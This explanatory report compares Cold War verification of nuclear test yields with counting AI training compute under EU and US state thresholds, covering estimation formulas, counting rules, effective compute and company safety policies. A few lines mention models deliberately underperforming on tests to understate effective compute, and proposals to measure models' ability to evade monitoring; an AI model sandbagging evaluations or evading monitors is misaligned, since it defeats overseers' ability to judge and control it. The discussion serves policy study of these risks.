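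The administration put CORRTEX's accuracy at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock. The method's formula came from experience with American tests, and near 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the distance from the bomb would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could be just as accurate once someone had calibrated the Soviet site. CORRTEX could provide the known yields for that calibration, and the foreign teams could then leave.

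In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. According to a newspaper report cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX, the method the United States favoured, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada explosion, while the Soviets' distant seismic stations gave 140. The CORRTEX estimate apparently put the United States over the treaty limit. US officials replied that the test was within the limit, and they may well have been right, because an estimate of 160 kilotons with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is consistent with a yield anywhere from about 123 to 208.

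More evidence came in 1989, when Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests. Ringdal (1989) compared some of them with recordings from a Norwegian seismic station. For the four explosions that van der Vink and Paine plot, every Norwegian measurement is within a factor of 1.3 of the published yield. The sample is small, but the measurements were this close even though the station was far from Kazakhstan and the signals were weak. The US government had the yields of six more Soviet tests, including the joint experiment, but would not release them to outside researchers.

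In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the words "likely violation" and reported only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister attributes the change to the on-site measurements and a proper allowance for geology, though relations between the two countries had also improved. A new protocol, signed that June, gave each country the right to measure the other's tests on site if their planned yields exceeded 50 kilotons, and to use data from seismic stations inside the testing country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, a month before the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

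### What a numerical limit needs

The treaty set the same limit in kilotons for both governments, but the unit alone gave them no way to tell whether a test was within it. They needed a formula for estimating yield, calibrated at both countries' test sites, and enough access to check the yields used in the calibration. They also needed to agree on how much error to allow. The negotiators had accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because a bomb can turn out stronger than its designers planned. But they had not settled how high an estimate would prove a breach.

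The Office of Technology Assessment compares a reading of 160 kilotons to a car measured at 58.7 miles an hour where the limit is 55. Police would probably ignore that speed, since their instruments are not that precise. By the same standard, it would take a reading of about 180 or 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. In 1974 officials had accepted accuracy to within a factor of two, but by the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the figure claimed for CORRTEX.

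A limit on AI training compute could lead to a similar dispute. An outsider's estimate of that compute depends partly on how close a laboratory's chips came to their top speed. If the outsider uses one laboratory's figure for another whose chips run further below their top speed, every estimate for the second laboratory will be too high. Checking the estimates against a few training runs of known size would correct the error, though looking at more runs would not. Someone independent, such as an outside evaluator working inside the laboratory, would have to confirm those sizes.

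## Can laboratories count training compute in the same way?

Laboratories could count training compute in the same way, since a FLOP is the same in every data centre and needs no conversion factor. At present, though, they can differ in how they estimate the number of operations and in which operations they count as training. The choice of what to include can change a total by a fifth, or by a factor of more than thirty when a large model is used to train a small one.

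### Two methods

One method starts from the chips. The laboratory multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50 percent utilisation as typical for large training runs.

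The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example. A language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 percent, so the compute is

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

With a utilisation of 30 percent, it would be about 4.0 × 10²³.

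The other method starts from the model. It needs the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up the training text:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If the model reads the same text several times, each reading counts.

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP, because the program has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs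 the second calculation to correct the layer before.

Only parameters used to process a given token should count. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion of them for each token, *P* is 100 billion. Counting the full trillion would overstate the compute by a factor of ten.

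### Why the methods disagree

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips would finish this in about 26 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates would estimate 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they assumed 50 percent utilisation, and 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they assumed 30 percent.

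The peak speed can also be uncertain, because it depends on the arithmetic precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers trained it for a week on one chip but did not report the precision. The choice of precision alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

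Chips also perform operations that the second formula leaves out. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, without improving the model.

The second formula is an approximation. Epoch AI calculates the training compute for the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models now follow. It had about 210 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from 62 million parameters in tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers, which the model looks up without multiplying anything. Such tables make up a much smaller share of a large model's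 parameters, so the formula works better for the models that regulators care about.

Both methods also depend on what counts as one operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one fused instruction. Epoch AI counts this instruction as two FLOP, to match how manufacturers state the speed of their chips. The factor of six in the Commission's formula implies the same choice. A laboratory that counted it as one would report half as much compute for the same training run.

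Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because the chip method usually requires a guess about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, also considers the count from the design more precise. Its *Measuring Training Compute* accepts both methods, and suggests that a company might use the chip method for a first estimate and do the more careful count only if the result is near a threshold.

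### What belongs to a model's training?

The rules on what to include differ partly because the organizations that wrote them want different things from the number. The Commission has to decide which models fall under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so it asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's members would have to do the counting, and its rules focus on work that ends up in the final model. Epoch AI wants to compare models over many years, using what their developers have disclosed.

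In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry mainly that developers will game the count. They propose seven principles, under which regulators should count everything a developer spends on the way to the final system, but exempt openly available resources and work that only reduces risks to society. Regulators should also accept reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and regularly update the thresholds and counting rules. The thresholds should be separate because a developer can trade compute for money, for example by using a lot of compute to generate text cheaply with a model instead of paying people much more to write it.

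These rules matter a lot for synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those 10. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt, since a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. Casper and colleagues would also count the compute a developer uses to create its own data, while the Frontier Model Forum has no specific rule about synthetic data.

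Reinforcement learning involves similar work, since the model writes out all its attempts. The Commission counts all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, and its rule on synthetic data appears to cover the attempts as well. The Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores the attempts. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model, in a separate column. These choices matter more than they once did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, observes that gains in capability used to come mainly from pretraining, but that newer methods make it harder to separate training a model from running it.

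Developers also abandon many training runs. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these out of the count because no information from them goes directly into the final model. The Commission exempts experiments that help only through what people learn from them. Casper and colleagues object that excluding abandoned versions lets a developer hide a large part of a project, though they accept that it is hard to tell which model a piece of basic research belongs to. Under their rule, a laboratory that experiments a lot would report more compute than one that got the same model on its first attempt. This is more useful for measuring the effort behind a model than for predicting what the model can do.

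Some developers build one model by merging others. The Commission adds up the compute behind all the merged parameters, and Epoch AI includes earlier models used as components. The Frontier Model Forum does the same if the developer trains the combined model further. If the parts only work side by side, like a chatbot and a separate safety filter, the Forum counts each one as its own model. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers leave out part of a system. But unlike the Commission, they would exempt an existing open model that a developer builds on, because records of how such models were made are often unreliable and anyone can use the models.

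The largest differences come from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then generates a trillion tokens for the student. Generating them takes another 10²⁴ FLOP, because it requires only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training the student, which has 20 billion parameters, on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

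The Commission exempts the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would include the teacher's training, for a total of about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 38 times as much. They call the exemption a loophole and point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model leaves out the cost of R1, another model that helped to teach it. The Commission's draft guidelines counted the teacher's training, but the final version exempts it without explanation. One argument for the exemption is that a laboratory that trained ten students from the same teacher would otherwise count the teacher's training ten times. But much of a student's ability may come from the training compute that its total leaves out.

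The main differences are as follows:

| Does it count? | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Epoch AI | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Yes, like any other | Yes, like any other | Yes, like any other | No specific rule |
| Developer's own synthetic data | Yes, unless public | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Not if only people learned from them | No | No specific rule | Yes |
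| Training of a teacher model | No | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes, unless already open |
| Models merged into one | Yes | Yes, if trained further together | Yes | Yes, unless already open |
| Results calculated again to save memory | No | No | No specific rule | Yes |

There is more agreement about precision. The Frontier Model Forum treats all operations equally, whatever their precision, because it considers their total number the main driver of capability. The rule is simple, but a laboratory that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can report up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

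### A model near the EU threshold

The AI Act places additional duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model with 100 billion active parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, is below that threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the laboratory counts only pretraining.

Now suppose that the laboratory used a model of the same size to write 6 trillion tokens of synthetic data, and kept the best quarter for training. Writing them took

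2 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In reinforcement learning, the model then wrote 750 billion tokens of attempts and learned from them. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token for writing and 6 for learning, this took

8 × 10¹¹ × 7.5 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Together these add 20 percent to the pretraining compute, and the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the line.

The rule on discarded samples alone can determine whether the total crosses the threshold. If the laboratory counted only the quarter of the synthetic data that it kept, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. If it had made the data public, none of the compute for generating it would count, and the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, the total could rise to 1.38 × 10²⁵ if the chips repeated every forward pass in pretraining to save memory, before adding any abandoned runs.

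The Commission also lets a developer use any method that it believes to be accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports, which is similar to the accuracy that the United States claimed for measuring nuclear tests on site. For this model, an estimate of 8.4 × 10²⁴ would be acceptable, although it is on the other side of the threshold from the true figure. The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower tolerance, which applies only to simplifications in the formula, such as ignoring minor parts of the model. Together, these must change the total by less than 5 percent.

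A 20 percent difference in compute probably has little effect on what a model can do, so these rules separate models near the threshold that are otherwise much alike. The AI Act partly allows for this. A model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to be among the most capable, and its developer can try to rebut that presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

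### The thresholds in December 2026

Laws in the EU and three American states use compute thresholds:

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Suggests that a model is "general-purpose", if it generates language, or images or video from text | Not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it | Enforceable with fines since 2 August 2026 |
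| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety and transparency duties | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties and a yearly independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The Commission chose 10²³ floating-point operations because that is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only a guide, since a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as much compute.

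A May 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards for them were late, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

American states have copied much of their wording from one another. California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts "integer or floating-point operations" from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's amended law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), has the same clause. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, abandoned runs or merged models, so a developer near 10²⁶ FLOP would have to decide how to treat them without detailed guidance like the Commission's. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third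 state with such a law in July 2026.

According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version of New York's RAISE Act enacted in December 2025 covered models above a compute threshold, and also any model that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from one of them. The definitions now in the statute, which the governor signed in March 2026, dropped this provision. A small model distilled from a very large one could therefore fall below the threshold in New York, as it could in the EU.

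The thresholds may change again soon. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Compute meets the first criterion well because developers have to plan for it in advance, but better training methods keep changing what a given number of FLOP can achieve.

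Lawmakers are also considering stricter rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes letting the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill that could limit the computing resources AI companies use. Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. A legal limit on compute would give developers a stronger reason than the present thresholds do to keep their totals down, and the details of the counting rules would matter more.

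### What laboratories disclose

The public may not learn how much compute a model used, even when the model crosses a threshold. When a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or its developer learns that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how the developer reached it. California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must cover such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not state its training compute.

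Leading laboratories seldom volunteer details of their training compute. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others had released reasoning models, but that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. The researchers had to rely partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

Outsiders therefore depend heavily on estimates like Epoch AI's. The group grades each estimate by the range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. That range is within a factor of 3 for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one, and about 31 for a "speculative" one. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have a range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, which is too wide to show whether the model is over the EU threshold or even the American one. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as a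 typical speculative case, for which it had to use secondhand reports about the chips and the length of training. Even US estimates of Soviet nuclear tests were much tighter, with an uncertainty of a factor of two.

When even the chips are unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how other models' scores rise with their training compute. These estimates can help fill gaps in a table, but using them as evidence that compute predicts capability would be circular, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of studies of that question.

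A laboratory's own records would allow much better checks. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two counting methods, since a false figure would have to fit both the chips and the model. Companies that rent out computing power could also confirm how much a laboratory used without seeing the model.

The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would also help readers compare laboratories that follow different counting rules. If the laboratory near the EU threshold listed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 1.2 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data and 6 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning, a reader could add up only the items that another laboratory had counted and compare the totals.

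## Can a conversion factor correct compute for better algorithms?

Researchers can calculate a factor that corrects training compute for better methods, but its value depends on the test they use, the size of the model and the older method they choose for comparison. They call the corrected figure effective compute. It is the number of FLOP that a reference training method would have needed to produce a model as good as the one the laboratory trained:

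conversion factor = FLOP the reference method would need ÷ FLOP actually used

effective compute = conversion factor × FLOP actually used

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) calls the factor the compute-equivalent gain. For example, it compares the transformer with earlier translation models. The best earlier model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, so the factor is 23. A larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a group of earlier models that took 1.2 × 10²¹, so the factor is 52.

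The conversion factor for an explosive is the same kind of ratio, but an engineer can check it by detonating TNT. Nobody is likely to use 10²⁶ FLOP to test a method from 2017, so researchers usually train small models with the reference method, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate to the size they need.

### One training run, two factors

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The reference method would need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the model's score on a mathematics test, but only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match its score on a test of general knowledge. The conversion factor is therefore 4 on the first test and 1.5 on the second. A rule for models above 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute would apply to this model if the factor came from the mathematics test, but not if it came from the general knowledge test.

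If the factors are averaged, the result depends on how the tests are weighted. If the two tests count equally, the geometric mean is 2.4 and the model is above the threshold. If general knowledge has three times the weight of mathematics, the mean is 1.9 and the model is below it. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice doesn't depend on how much computation took place.

Real differences between tests can be much larger. In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it with further reinforcement learning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the writers estimate that the same amount of additional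 pretraining would have made almost no difference. The conversion factor for o1 would therefore be very large on the mathematics test but about 1 if measured by pretraining loss, because the reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

### Factors from small models

Sanderson and colleagues also measured the factor directly. They trained two small language models based on nanoGPT, a simple open version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps and recorded its error on text it had not seen. They then added one improvement at a time and counted how many steps the new version needed to reach the same error. If it needed 25,000, the factor was 2. If a version never reached that error, they compared how long it and the original model had taken to reach the new version's lowest error.

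Several of the improvements change attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory. FlashAttention rearranges the arithmetic so the chip spends less time moving data. Rotary embeddings represent word order, and layer normalization keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range.

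| Improvement | Factor at 50 million parameters | Factor at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Those three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The three improvements that helped the smaller model had a combined factor of 3.48 in that model and only 1.80 in one about twice the size. A laboratory that applied the smaller model's factor to the larger model would overstate the larger model's effective compute by 93 percent. Multiplying the improvements' separate factors would also slightly overstate the combined factor, giving 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger.

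Sparse attention and multi-query attention made the smaller model worse. They reportedly made the larger model only slightly worse, which Sanderson and colleagues take as a sign that such methods help only at greater scale. But the figures for the larger model are doubtful. The same results list a lower error for both methods than for the unmodified model, which by the paper's formula should give a factor of at least 1. If the errors are right, both methods helped. Two tiny models, neither trained to completion, are also weak evidence about models that take 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

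FlashAttention has a conversion factor of about 1 because it saves time but leaves the number of training steps almost unchanged. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips and a deadline could use the saved time to train a better model, but this would increase the FLOP it reports rather than the conversion factor.

### Why the factor changes with scale

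A model's error usually falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. Leaving aside the part of the error that no amount of training removes, the curve for the reference method is roughly

error = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

where *C* is the compute and *A* and *a* are constants found by experiment. A newer method has its own constants, *B* and *b*. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute that the reference method would need, and dividing by *C* gives

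conversion factor = (*A* / *B*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the last term is 1 and the factor is the same for every model. If the newer method has the steeper curve, the factor grows with compute. For explosives, by contrast, the size of the charge cancels out because the Hopkinson-Cranz law applies the same cube root to all of them.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models of different sizes to compare a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before 2017, and with a "retro" transformer that lacked the later improvements. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the modern transformer's conversion factor relative to the LSTM was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. The factor therefore grew about 2.6 times for every tenfold increase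 in compute. At the same rate, it would be about 14,000 at 10²³ FLOP, where Epoch AI reads more than 20,000 from the extended curve.

Most of that gain comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which researchers worked out in 2022 and call Chinchilla scaling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the old balance went uncorrected for years partly because it did little harm until training runs became very large. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured added little.

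The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷, so the figure for 10²³ FLOP is extrapolated across at least five powers of ten. American seismologists were off by a factor of two or more when they applied a formula from Nevada to Kazakhstan, even though they had data from real explosions of the right size. The study is good evidence that the factor depends on scale, but only weak evidence of its value at the scale of today's models.

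Even a laboratory with all its own data has to choose the scale at which it measures the gain from better algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is 3.3. But if the company had used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Both figures are correct. The first is the gain for the model the company built, and the second is the gain if its compute had stayed the same.

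### How fast do the methods improve?

If everyone knew the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a regulator could skip the separate measurements and correct each model's compute by its date. A rate of 3 means that developers need a third as much compute as a year earlier to get the same capability. Epoch AI has collected estimates of this rate, including one from a 2024 study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues. The collection also has estimates from two 2025 studies, one by Ho and colleagues and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which include some gains from later training.

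| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler statistical fit | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Epoch AI's guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Over three years, a threefold annual improvement in algorithms compounds to a factor of 27, and a tenfold improvement to a factor of 1,000. A model trained in 2026 with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have an effective compute, by 2023 standards, of either 1.4 × 10²⁷ or 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These figures differ by a factor of about 37, and a regulator could not enforce a limit on a quantity that uncertain.

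Some of the spread comes from a shortage of data. To estimate the rate, a researcher needs each model's release date, capability and training compute, but the leading laboratories seldom disclose training compute. One common method fits a line through the models that each reached a certain score with less compute than any model before them. With few such models, the line can imply an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and by Epoch AI's estimate used a fifth of the compute. Fivefold progress every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. It is more likely that one company was more efficient than the other.

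One of the more elaborate statistical estimates of algorithmic progress used a model that assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could greatly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A regulator that applied a single yearly factor to every laboratory would be making the same assumption, and would credit an inefficient laboratory with progress that its competitors had made.

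The estimates also depend on the rules for counting compute, which may leave out the training of a teacher model. DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute, an apparent gain of thirty to forty times. Better data can also reduce the compute a model needs, and Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Tenfold progress a year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Their designs don't look different enough to produce that gain, but better data would help explain it.

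Some of the measured progress may come from larger training runs, because methods like the transformer gain more from additional compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply progress by a factor of 2.23 a year at 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies. The evidence supports a factor of several a year, but it doesn't support choosing 3 over 10.

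### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies nonetheless wrote effective compute into their safety policies, to decide when a model had changed enough to need new tests for dangerous capabilities. Thomas Larsen quotes two of these policies in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. OpenAI said it would run tests "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase" or a major breakthrough in methods, but did not define effective compute. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in technique, and said it would track it through measures such as the error on a set of test text. Google DeepMind's policy also used the idea.

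Larsen objects that such policies left out most of what a reader would need to calculate the number. Anthropic named a measure, but not the baseline techniques or the model size for the comparison. It also did not explain how to treat improvements, such as letting the model reason step by step, that make it much better at tasks without changing its error on text. If the imaginary laboratory with factors of 4 and 1.5 had trained its previous model with the reference method and 10²⁵ FLOP, OpenAI's rule would have required new tests if the factor was based on the mathematics score, but not if it was based on the general knowledge score.

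He also points out that a conversion factor can exaggerate small differences in capability if the reference method stops improving. Suppose an LSTM would need a million times as much compute to gain one more point on some test. A transformer that scored one point higher would then have a conversion factor of a million, though the two models would be almost equally capable. If no LSTM could reach the higher score, the factor would not exist. A more recent reference method would put off this problem, but every change of reference would also change the effective compute of every model on record, just as a new value for TNT would change the stated size of every bomb.

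Larsen would drop the conversion and use test scores directly. A company could run a cheap, simple benchmark often, and run the thorough tests whenever the score rose by, say, 5 percentage points. One objection is that developers can manipulate a benchmark more easily than a count of operations. Larsen replies that effective compute has the same weakness, because it also depends on a benchmark. A developer could make its model do badly on the relevant test and then report that effective compute had hardly risen.

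This seems right for a trigger inside one company, which can compare each model with the previous one on the same test. It is less useful to outsiders comparing two companies, unless both use the same test in the same way. Effective compute has the same requirement because it is a test score converted into FLOP, although the unit makes it look like a physical measurement.

Anthropic's more recent proposals rely on measurements of the models themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses how laboratories might slow AI development until they can control it better. According to 机器之心's Chinese account of the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wants to track pretraining loss, capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None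 of these measurements needs to be converted into FLOP. However, they are proposals for the industry, and a company's own safety policy may still use a different trigger.

### Raw compute as a first filter

When Larsen's post appeared, one reader asked why policies didn't simply use the actual number of FLOP. Larsen answered that after a large improvement in methods, two models with the same count could differ widely in capability. Lennart Heim accepts that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a threshold should only pick out models for closer examination. Tests of those models would then determine what, if anything, their developers have to do.

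The raw count has practical advantages for that job. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so precautions such as better security can be in place during the run. It also spares small developers, because large runs are expensive. At Heim's assumed price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, and at 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $126 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $13 million.

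Heim also argues that developers can't easily get round a compute threshold, since using less compute generally produces a less capable and less risky model. This holds for a given design and training method, but not between laboratories with better and worse methods, or between this year's methods and last year's. If a remedy is necessary, Heim suggests adjusting the threshold, which the EU's AI Act lets the Commission do as algorithms improve. To lower a threshold, a regulator needs only a rough idea of the pace of progress, not a separate factor for each model.

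Epoch AI and its co-authors reach a similar conclusion but have more doubt about the future. Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its law, so a simple total was a fair guide to capability. The total has become less informative as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation. They still expect the most capable models to come from the developers that spend the most on compute, and think the count could identify models that deserve scrutiny. But if the counted compute keeps shrinking as a share of what makes models capable, the count may no longer identify those models either.

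### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability and some that had taken much less compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in revealing this but thought it too important to keep secret. The American state laws all set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

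According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which the state laws also count. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov observes that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The disclosure shows that a filter set at 10²⁶ FLOP would let through models that were among the most capable in the world when they came out, but it doesn't show that the company's best model was below that line.

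Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore use more compute every year while each of its models stayed below the threshold.

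Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. It can't see the competitors' figures, however. He also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

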